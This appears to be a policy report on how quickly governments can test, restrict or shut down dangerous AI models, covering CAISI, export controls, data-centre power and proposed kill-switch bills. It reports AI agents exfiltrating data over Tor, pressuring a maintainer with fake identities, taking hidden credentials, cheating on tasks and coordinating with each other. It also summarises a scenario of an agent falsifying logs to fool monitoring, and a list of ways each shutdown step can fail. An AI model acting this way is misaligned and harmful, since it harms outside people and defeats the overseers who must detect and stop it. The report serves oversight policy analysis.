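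On the morning of 28 July, UK AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. An agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. UK AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, then reviewed them with automated scanning and expert reading. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, all between 25 and 28 July. It disclosed them on 4 August, a week after the alert, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

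Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3 percent). These rates are a poor basis for comparing the models because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had created. One agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort. UK AISI was also testing its cyber range, so it had not designed the runs to measure how often agents attack outsiders.

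UK AISI could report in a week because it controlled the machines and held all the records. It was less prepared to contain the agents. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. The alert came from general security monitoring because nobody had built a monitor to watch the tests as they ran. In an emergency, testers would be more hurried and the model would already be suspected of being dangerous, so they could easily cause another incident. UK AISI has since begun adding real-time monitoring and tighter network controls, which take time to build, but it can reuse them in later tests.

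### An outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

Outsiders took longer to find out what OpenAI's agents had done at Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered its role on 20 July. From 29 July, two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI's discovery and four weeks after their first visit.

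The investigators had planned to stay for only two days. But their first report raised questions about how OpenAI had compiled its data, so they returned on 5 August, and again on 15 August for a more complete set of records. The extra visits corrected at least one misunderstanding. They had taken "PHASEONE" for a stage of one of the agents' projects, but it was part of the name of an agent that helped organise hundreds of others. A government relying on the first findings would have had a less accurate picture of how the agents coordinated.

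The three investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts. They could not read all of this, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable". OpenAI gave them free API credits to run models, and they estimate that they used about $400,000 worth. Data, staff and computing power therefore all limited the investigation, even though OpenAI cooperated.

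OpenAI also decided which dates the investigators could cover and could remove non-public information from their report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes. But METR acknowledges that concern that its report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in affected some of its drafting decisions. Investigators with legal powers of access would have less reason to worry about this, but their work would not necessarily be much faster, because someone at the company would still have to find and explain the right records.

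The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's planned fixes. A fuller investigation would examine whether particular training had taught the model to misbehave and whether the fixes would stop it from misbehaving again. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

### Who tests models for the US government?

In July a House committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, about the Fable 5 order. He said the decision was "based on our evaluation of the risks". S&P Global (2026) reports that when a member pressed him on whether his bureau had done that analysis, he replied that assessment was CAISI's function. He also said that the letter did not need review by other departments.

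Transformer describes a less orderly process. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, but its findings apparently had little influence on officials. Outsiders cannot check either account against CAISI's results, because in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. On 26 June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports of this decision. CAISI still appears to have had its results in time for officials to use them. It already had a testing agreement with Anthropic and staff who knew how to run the tests.

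The US center for AI safety has much less capacity than its British counterpart, UK AISI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. IFP counts about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year by including a loan from a federal technology fund. According to Transformer, UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year including overheads, so $10 million would pay for 28 of them, with almost nothing left for computing power. API credits alone for an investigation like METR's would cost 4 percent of that $10 million.

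More money may be coming, but hiring staff with it will take time. The White House requested $27 million for CAISI for the 2027 fiscal year, while IFP estimates that the centre needs $84 million a year to do everything expected of it. A House bill would provide $20 million a year and write the centre into law. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, believes the centre needs closer to $100 million. It also reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told lawmakers that suitable experts could easily earn more in the private sector.

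Emergency testing is also only a small part of what the government expects from CAISI. In March, a presentation by NIST (2026) listed CAISI's focus areas, which included encouraging the use of American AI at home and abroad, following competition with China, and supporting the secure deployment of American models.

The centre's leadership has changed repeatedly. The White House removed one director in April after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*, and the head of NIST became acting director. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. In November, ABC News said that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office.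 Closer ties to the White House could shorten the decision lag, since test results would reach senior officials sooner. But critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings, and a developer that disputed a finding would have more reason to call it political.

### The voluntary testing framework

On 2 June, ten days before the order against Fable 5, President Trump gave officials 60 days to design a way for developers to let the government test models early. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer can ask whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, using a classified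 process for measuring their cyber abilities. The 2 June order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

The White House announced on 3 August that it had met the deadline, but it would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). It still had not published the framework in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026).

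If developers take part, the government could have test results before a model reaches the public, leaving much less work for the first days of an emergency. The classified process covers only cyber abilities, so officials worried about biological weapons would have to agree on a separate threshold. Neglecting open-source developers is a more serious gap, because tests after release would come too late to withhold the weights.

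The framework may also be less voluntary than it looks. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they don't follow the path in the order. Developers of closed models may therefore cooperate quickly, at least while they remember what happened to Fable 5.

Separately, the companies that signed the White House accord in September agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Hiring the auditors alone would take about three months from the signing. Auditors who already knew a company's systems could help in a later emergency.

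### When the existing tests are too easy

A testing body can have access, money and staff but still lack a suitable test. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR gives the model tasks that take people different amounts of time and fits a curve to its successes and failures.

This works only if the suite contains enough tasks near the crossing point. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and only 5 of its 228 tasks are that long. If a model completes three of those five, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate on such tasks runs from about 15 to 95 percent. Rerunning these tasks would show how consistently the model solves them, but little about how it would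 do on other long tasks.

METR had published the current version of this measure only in January, and by May its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours". IFP expects evaluations can run for many years before they need major updates. That may be true of a test for one specific danger, such as whether a model will give instructions for making a known weapon, but it looks much too optimistic for tests of how much difficult work a model can do by itself.

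Writing longer tasks is slow because someone has to check that they work. Having a skilled person attempt a week-long task takes about a week, though several people can work on different tasks at once. Errors in tasks are common enough to matter. In some of UK AISI's runs, the instructions misled the agent into believing that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond what the testers intended. METR found that the OpenAI agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given a task that was accidentally impossible. Better tasks might have prevented some of the trouble in both cases.

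### Days or months?

The record from 2026 is short, so these estimates are rough. All of them assume that the developer cooperates:

| Question | Main missing input | Likely time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a reported jailbreak work, and can other models do the same? | None | Days to two weeks | Anthropic's tests after the Fable 5 order |
| Does a new model exceed a known danger threshold? | None, if officials have agreed on the threshold | Days | CAISI's apparent test of Fable 5, UK AISI's runs |
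| What did a large group of agents do? | The developer's records | About a month for a first account | METR's investigation |
| Why did a model misbehave, and will the fix work? | Training records, further experiments | Weeks to months | METR's own estimate |
| Does a model have an ability that no existing test measures? | Tasks | Probably months | The limits of METR's suite |

Testers can also confirm a danger much faster than they can rule it out. One successful attack proves that a model can carry it out. If *n* independent runs contain no attack, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. To show that a model misbehaves in fewer than one run in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 clean runs. They can do many runs at once if they have enough computing power, so this is mainly a question of money. But the calculation assumes that the model behaves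 the same way in tests as elsewhere. More runs will not solve the problem if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, and UK AISI could not tell when its agents knew that they were affecting real people.

Some questions about a model require experiments with people. To measure directly whether a model helps beginners make a biological weapon, researchers would have to compare people who use it with people who do not, on safe laboratory work that requires similar skills. Cells and chemicals do not react faster during an emergency, so the researchers would have to wait for results, as RECOVERY's researchers had to wait to see which patients survived.

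Officials do not always have to wait for evaluation results before they halt a model, as the Fable 5 order showed. Lifting that order took much longer, partly because Anthropic had to test a new safeguard first. Slow evaluation may therefore prolong a halt more than it delays one, unless officials refuse to act without proof.

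## How quickly can computing power be restricted?

A government that cannot get a developer to halt a model could try to take away the hardware that runs it. This would matter most when other people hold copies of the weights, since every copy still needs chips and electricity. But "restricting compute" can mean four quite different actions, and only two of them would affect a model that is already running:

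| Action | Who can order it in the United States | What they need to know | Effect on a running model | Likely time from decision to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping chip exports | Commerce Department | The seller, the chip and the buyer | None | Hours to days |
| Refusing new data-centre connections | In Texas, the governor, through the state's regulators and grid operator | Which projects are waiting | None | About a day |
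| Cutting off a cloud customer | The cloud provider; officials in some cases | Which account runs the model | Stops it on that provider's machines | Hours to days if the provider agrees |
| Shutting down a running data centre | The site's operator; otherwise probably a court | The building, and its sources of power | Stops it at that site | Minutes to hours if the operator agrees, otherwise days to weeks |

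The times for willing companies are based on precedents, but the estimate for an unwilling data-centre operator is a guess because there is no good precedent for it.

### Why running a model takes so little hardware

Officials must find the model before they can cut off a customer or shut down a building. In the Brown University white paper *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out that running a model takes far less compute than training it. The sites that could run a dangerous system are therefore smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have produced it.

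The difference comes from the amount of text involved. Models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As a rough rule, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and running the model takes two. Training on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about as much arithmetic as generating 60 trillion. An agent writing 100 tokens a second would need

60 trillion / (100 × 31.5 million seconds a year) ≈ 19,000 years

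to generate that many. Developers finish training in months by using tens of thousands of chips or more at once.

Running one copy of an AI model mainly requires enough memory to hold its weights. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, for example, takes up about 744 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so ten chips could hold the model, and two standard servers with eight chips each would leave some memory free for running it. Together, the servers draw about 20 kilowatts at most, less than many roadside chargers for electric cars, so an electricity company would have no reason to notice them.

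A stolen or runaway model could start on a few servers, where officials looking for large data centres would miss it. Serving millions of customers or running a thousand agents at full speed takes far more hardware.

### Stopping chip exports

The Commerce Department can restrict chip sales with the same kind of "is informed" letter that it used against Claude Fable 5. On 26 August 2022, it told Nvidia that the company needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China, with immediate effect. On 9 April 2025, it did the same for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. In both cases, officials knew the seller, the product and the destination, and had the legal power to act. Both were reuse tasks, and the implementation lag was close to zero.

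Keeping track of where chips go is harder. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even at an office elsewhere. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a newer set of worldwide licensing requirements. National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) describes industry-wide confusion about how this affected the older requirement. Some sellers may have concluded that they could supply Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries without a licence.

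An anonymous paper about this loophole, dated Friday 29 May 2026, circulated in Washington. The department posted guidance on Sunday 31 May confirming that sellers still needed a licence, according to Khaleej Times' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026), a Reuters report. One industry source estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips had already gone through. Two days is a fast response to the paper, but the loophole had been open for a year. The guidance changed nothing for Nvidia, because the Commerce Department had already required it to have a licence in a letter to the company, which left less room for confusion than a general rule.

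Neither kind of order affects chips that a buyer already has. According to Hogan Lovells (2026), the May guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they had received without a proper licence. Export controls can limit how much computing power a country will have in a year or two, but they would be almost useless against a model that is already causing harm.

### Pausing grid connections in Texas

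On 3 August 2026 Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, ordered an audit of every data centre applying to connect to the state's main electricity grid. No project could move forward until the audit was complete, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). Abbott was worried about blackouts, water and the effects on local communities rather than dangerous AI, but the order is still a useful test of how quickly a state can stop new computing capacity.

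The first effect came within a day of Abbott's letter. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) reported that ERCOT, which operates the grid, had announced it would miss its 7 August deadline for classifying large projects. Developers could not connect without ERCOT's approval, so ERCOT could stop new connections by withholding it.

The pause did not affect sites that were already running. In Abilene, where Oracle is developing a campus for the Stargate project with OpenAI, six of eight buildings had been delivered by 10 September. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the last two came online around 1 November, according to Kern's *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (2026), but Oracle has not confirmed this. The order may also not have applied to projects in about 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region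 or to projects that generate all their own power, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026).

More developers are trying to avoid the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 US projects, with 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, that plan to generate most of their power on site. These projects may still need approval from other regulators. In July, a New Mexico official rejected a gas pipeline meant to supply one of them, a 2.5-gigawatt campus for Oracle.

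On 21 September Abbott widened the pause by telling the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres. Campaign groups then noticed that some construction permits were still going through. The regulator suspended those permits, shut down its entire automated filing system and required paper forms, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. An order to stop approvals can evidently take longer to carry out when software handles the applications.

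Deciding which projects could go ahead took months. Applicants had asked ERCOT for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the highest demand the grid had ever met, and officials did not know how many of the projects were real. By 5 November, applicants had answered ERCOT's questions for 93 percent of 465 projects. ERCOT planned to report its findings on 10 December, 129 days after Abbott's letter. The environmental regulator resumed normal reviews on 16 November without waiting for that report.

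As with Fable 5, the pause on connections was easier to impose than to end, and politics may prolong it. Abbott lost re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals on hold until legislators passed new laws.

### What cloud providers know about their customers

Many organisations rent computing power from a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft, which can suspend an account quickly. On 9 January 2021 Amazon told the social network Parler that it would stop hosting the site because of violent posts, and it did so at the end of the next day. Parler was back online with another host on 15 February, so the effect of a suspension may not last long.

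Government action can also lead a provider to cut off a customer. The European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, on 18 July 2025. Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services within days, then restored them by the end of the month after Nayara went to court. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft was dealing with a dangerous AI model, and both knew which customer to cut off.

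In an AI emergency, a cloud provider might not know who its customer is. It has a name and a means of payment for each customer, and it must avoid doing business with people under US sanctions. But the United States has no general rule requiring it to verify customers' identities. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write such a rule for foreign customers. The department published a proposal three years later, which would also have required providers to report foreign customers who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office in January 2025 without finalizing it.

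Providers abroad now face a narrower duty. Chinese companies that could not legally buy the most advanced chips had been renting them in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security first advised in 2009 that its rules did not cover such renting. It repeated this advice in 2014, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

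The Bureau of Industry and Security reversed course in November 2026 with its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. Companies now need a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre if they know it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Suppliers must ask whether the data centre has such customers. The data centre is expected to check who owns and controls its customers, and a refusal to provide enough information counts as a warning sign, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A separate January rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires "rigorous Know Your Customer" checks on remote users as a condition of some chip sales to China.

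The November threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the threshold is equal to

12,000,000 / (1,979 × 8) ≈ 758 chips.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of about 750. A limit of that size could hinder a Chinese company that wants to train a frontier model, but it is more than 70 times what GLM-5.2 needs to run. The checks also concern who owns the customer, so a data centre could carry them out perfectly and still not know which model an American customer was running.

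The bureau announced the rule on 15 November, and it took effect four days later (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Officials could move this fast because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 let them skip the usual public consultation (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Data centres that already serve the affected companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Even that is short compared with the years Chinese companies had spent openly renting these chips.

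The legal basis may also be weak. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) observes that the bureau lobbied for a bill on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one, before issuing the rule under existing law. The bureau now maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited this kind of renting. A court might disagree, but companies have to decide whether to comply before they find out, as with the Fable 5 order.

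### The ladder from monitoring to cutting the power

Colgan and colleagues ask what would happen if US officials concluded tomorrow that an AI system had escaped its operator's control and had to be stopped by cutting its electricity. They conclude that "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law". They treat a power cut as the last and least precise of six steps, each of which can fail:

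1. The developer, or the company using the model, detects the problem through monitoring. This fails if the system hides what it is doing or nobody is watching closely enough.
2. The developer or cloud provider disconnects the system from the network and cancels its login credentials. The system may hold credentials that nobody knows about.
3. The developer shuts down the model. Copies may be running on machines it does not control.
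4. The data-centre operator shuts down the facility. The operator may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time.
5. Officials force network companies to disconnect the facility. They would have to reach many private companies, since one missed connection could be enough, and the legal powers are untested or poorly suited to the purpose.
6. A utility, grid operator or government cuts off grid electricity. Backup power may keep the facility running, or the system may have access to computers abroad.

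For a while in July, OpenAI's agents got past the first two steps using credentials the company did not know they had taken.

The paper illustrates the problem using the example of a medium-sized firm that licenses a frontier model and adapts it for cybersecurity work. The firm runs its agent on rented capacity in a shared data centre, so the original developer cannot switch it off. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, creates new credentials for itself and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It also gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

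Colgan and colleagues chose this moderate danger deliberately. They accept that officials might ignore legal obstacles if an emergency threatened civilisation. They also limit their analysis to systems that cannot quickly move elsewhere, because cutting power to one building would be pointless if the agent could first copy itself to another. That leaves a fairly narrow range of cases in which a power cut is both necessary and useful. For these cases, the paper identifies five failure modes, including difficulty locating the system, backup power, and several uncertainties about the law and about which institutions would act.

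Backup power is the best documented of these problems. In July 2024 a voltage fluctuation in northern Virginia caused 60 data centres to disconnect from the grid at once and switch to on-site generators, a standard way to protect their equipment, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Big Tech’s data center boom poses new risk to US grid operators* (2025), a Reuters report. These data centres were designed to keep working when the grid failed, so if a utility cut one off, it would probably switch to its generators in the same way. Many sites store enough diesel for at least a day and can have more delivered.

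A sudden disconnection can also disrupt the grid for other users. The Belfer Center reports that the Virginia incident left 1,500 megawatts of surplus power on the grid, which forced operators to make emergency adjustments to prevent failures from spreading. 404 Media describes another case in which a single data centre's disconnection made lights flicker in homes from Washington to Chicago. Grid operators could avoid some of this disruption by reducing the supply gradually, but that would give the AI system more time.

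Federal officials have a fast emergency power over data centres that are already running, but they use it to reduce demand on the grid while the computers stay on. When a heat wave threatened blackouts in summer 2026, the Energy Department let a grid operator tell data centres to use their backup generators. Spotlight PA (2026) counted six such authorisations since May for PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states, and one for a grid operator further west. The department had issued a similar order during a winter storm, when the energy secretary estimated that backup generators could supply 35 gigawatts, according to Fortune (2026).

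Texas has a comparable power. Under a June 2025 law, the grid operator can cut electricity to large data centres in an emergency. State senator Phil King, who co-wrote the law, wanted to prevent a repeat of the 2021 winter blackouts, in which more than 200 people died (O'Donovan, *Memories of deadly winter blackouts haunt the Texas data center boom*). The law's duties apply to sites that use at least 75 megawatts (Troutman, 2026), thousands of times more than two servers need. Lawmakers also wrote it for electricity shortages, but a dangerous model could be running when there is plenty of power.

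Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, says in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that shutting down a single data centre could be "trivially easy". He is right about the physical task if the operators cooperate, because they can turn off the servers or stop the generators themselves. This is why Colgan and colleagues place this step before any attempt to cut grid power. Those who think a shutdown would be hard differ from Vermeer mainly in what they assume about the operators.

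If the operator refuses, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route is through the courts. A US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day in an urgent case, without first hearing the other side. But government lawyers would need a legal claim and evidence that the system was running in that building. A falsified log or a dispute over who controls the servers could easily add days.

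It is also unclear who would go to court. Wasil and colleagues recommended in 2024 that the government settle which agencies are responsible for AI emergencies. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), Frazier still found it unclear who could order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. Colgan and colleagues add that current proposals focus on who should decide and neglect how to carry out the decision.

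### Could the Defense Production Act help?

Governments also have broad powers over industry that they can adapt to new emergencies. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president make companies accept government orders and fill them before other customers' orders. The president can also allocate scarce materials and pay companies to expand production.

On 27 March 2020 Trump ordered his health secretary to use the Defense Production Act to get ventilators from General Motors. The carmaker had a factory and workers available and was already working with Ventec, a small company that had a ventilator design. The health department signed a contract for 30,000 machines on 8 April, and the first reached hospitals later that month. General Motors finished the order around the end of August, about five months after Trump used the act. The act may have sped up the contract and the supply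 of parts, but the companies still had to set up a production line and train people to work on it. Because the work had already begun, it is hard to know how much later the ventilators would have arrived without compulsion.

With masks, too, compulsory powers quickly redirected existing supplies but could not quickly expand production. In April 2020 the government used the act to restrict exports of masks and gloves, which kept some existing stock in the country almost at once. Hospitals were still short of high-quality masks months later because manufacturers needed more machines to make the filter material.

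Data centres are already built, so the act should in principle work fast. The president might order a cloud provider to give government testers priority, which would help CAISI run thousands of evaluations within days. Shutting down a model is further from the act's purpose. Officials could argue that the power to allocate services and facilities lets them take computing power away from a dangerous user, but a court might reject using a law about production to stop an activity. Most of the act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them.

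The act could be more useful for finding hardware. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the act's information-gathering power to require companies to report the location of very large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Even if still in force, it would not cover the few servers needed to run one copy of a model.

Emergency economic powers fit better when the threat comes from abroad. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the president can declare a national emergency over a foreign threat and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. Trump's 2021 order on cloud customers relied on this act. If a foreign state had stolen a model and was running it on rented American servers, the president could probably order the provider to cut it off the same day. The provider would still have to work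 out which account to close, and that account might be in the name of an innocent-looking company.

Courts can slow these orders too. In August 2020 Trump used the 1977 act against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. A federal judge blocked the planned ban on new downloads on 27 September, hours before it was due to start, partly because the act does not let the president restrict the exchange of information. A company cut off from its AI model might make a similar argument.

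The agent in the Brown University scenario belongs to an American firm and runs in the United States, so the president would struggle to call it a foreign threat. If the agent moved to a data centre in another country, the 1977 act might apply, but US officials could no longer send anyone to switch off the machines.

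## Which preparations would speed up the slow AI tasks?

A government can turn a build task into a reuse task by creating the missing inputs before the next emergency. South Korea did this with disease testing after its 2015 MERS outbreak, which began in May when an infected traveller returned from the Middle East. The virus spread mainly through hospitals, infecting 186 people in the country and killing 38. Laboratories had no approved commercial test kit, and health officials had no quick legal way to let them use an unapproved one.

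### How South Korea prepared for testing

South Korea introduced emergency authorisation for test kits in 2016. It also gave its disease control agency more authority and planned for private hospitals and laboratories to share the testing in a large outbreak. On 17 December 2019, two weeks before WHO picked up the notice from Wuhan, officials and outside experts practised responding to an imaginary family who had caught an unknown pneumonia in China.

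On 27 January 2020, a week after South Korea confirmed its first COVID-19 case, officials met more than 20 companies, asked them for a test and promised quick approval. Eight days later, on 4 February, they authorised the first kit, from Kogene Biotech. Private hospitals and laboratories began testing on 7 February, and officials authorised a second kit, from Seegene, on 12 February.

South Korea's new law can't explain the difference by itself, because the United States has had an emergency authorisation law since 2004 and the FDA authorised the CDC's kit on 4 February too. South Korea's first kit came from a company that could manufacture in large quantities, and it went to laboratories that officials already expected to use. The American kit came from a small research laboratory, and the emergency declaration stopped hospitals from using their own tests.

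South Korea had other advantages, including a strong diagnostics industry and a smaller population, so its preparations probably deserve only part of the credit. Practice alone is not enough, since Britain had also held pandemic exercises and still had to build most of its testing and tracing system in 2020.

### Could Congress pass a law during the emergency?

Legislators can sometimes supply missing powers or money very quickly. Senate Republicans introduced the CARES Act on 19 March 2020. The Senate passed it 96–0 on 25 March, and two days later the House approved it and President Trump signed it. The law, worth about $2.2 trillion, took eight days to enact. But the Federal Reserve did not buy its first Main Street loan until 110 days after the signing, because it still had to build the programme.

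Congress could probably also authorise AI shutdowns within eight days if both parties were frightened enough, but that would be too slow for an emergency in which harmful software spreads within hours. Nor could legislation alone supply experienced model testers.

Lawmakers move much more slowly when nobody is forcing them to hurry. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. Representative Jay Obernolte, who drafted the original package with Lori Trahan, called it "a frustratingly slow process".

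The election on 3 November may help AI legislation, but the main obstacle is still a presidential veto. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could win the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, but doubts that Congress could override a veto, which takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives. Even if they all voted together, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to override Trump's veto. Wiblin sees signs that kill switches, which shut a model down on command, could attract that much support.

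### The proposed shutdown powers

By late November 2026, federal and state politicians had several proposals for a dedicated shutdown power, and Anthropic had written one of its own:

| Proposal | Who could order a halt | When | Status in late November |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | After a listed incident outside testing | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | In a House committee; a sponsor is rewriting it |
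| SAFE AI Act | Federal government | "Serious and immediate danger" | Outline published |
| California's recommendations | State officials | Imminent danger that the developer cannot or will not contain | Governor's staff have drafted bills |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage | Private draft |

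The most detailed public text is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. It covers systems that were trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power, are offered to others, and earned their operators at least $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days from enactment to require these companies to maintain the ability to cut off users, stop a model from answering and shut it down.

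The homeland security secretary could issue an emergency order after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. These incidents include a model interfering with a lawful shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor operator intended. Unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage would also count. The response must be proportionate, so the secretary might only require the company to slow the model down or disable one ability.

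The company would have to carry out the order "as soon as practicable", preserve the model's weights and records, and confirm that it had complied. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. After a hearing, the secretary could fine a company that defied an order up to $20 million a day, roughly 15 times the daily revenue of the smallest company covered.

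This procedure would be firmer than the export-control letter behind the Fable 5 order, but it might not have applied to Fable 5. A user who gets around a model's safeguards is misusing the model, which is different from the model pursuing its own goal. Nobody had shown that the jailbreak caused deaths or large losses. The revenue test could also exclude a model released this year, because it had no revenue last year, if the test applies to each model separately. The secretary could change the definitions by rule, but that would take time.

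The bill's exclusion for tests matters even more. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The sponsors had good reason to exclude ordinary safety tests, because testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour. But the exclusion should end when an agent leaves the test environment and harms someone outside it, and the bill does not make that clear.

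Two of Wasil and colleagues' three scenarios would also be hard to stop this way. Someone running stolen weights would not be a company with $500 million in revenue. If a model's weights had been published, its developer could obey an order and still be unable to reach other people's copies.

Lieu wants the bill passed before the current Congress ends, according to Broadband Breakfast. The bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November.

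WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which would create a power to suspend or restrict a company's AI development. The power could be used before anyone was harmed, and it would cover the development stage, when OpenAI's July incident occurred. The bill would also create a senior Commerce Department post for AI security, and the official in that post could license independent organisations to assess developers. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan was revising the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, her Republican co-author.

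Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published their SAFE AI Act outline on 19 November. They promise incident reporting, outside checks, civil penalties and emergency authority (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). They were still consulting experts on the bill's text, so it is too early to judge how quickly anyone could use that authority.

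### California's recommendations

California published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, the recommendations of an expert panel, on 18 November. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the state's shutdown power would apply when a developer refuses or is unable to contain a dangerous system. Officials would therefore have to contact the developer first, which should take hours if they can reach the company. If the company disputed the danger, as Anthropic did in June, officials would have to decide for themselves whether it was imminent.

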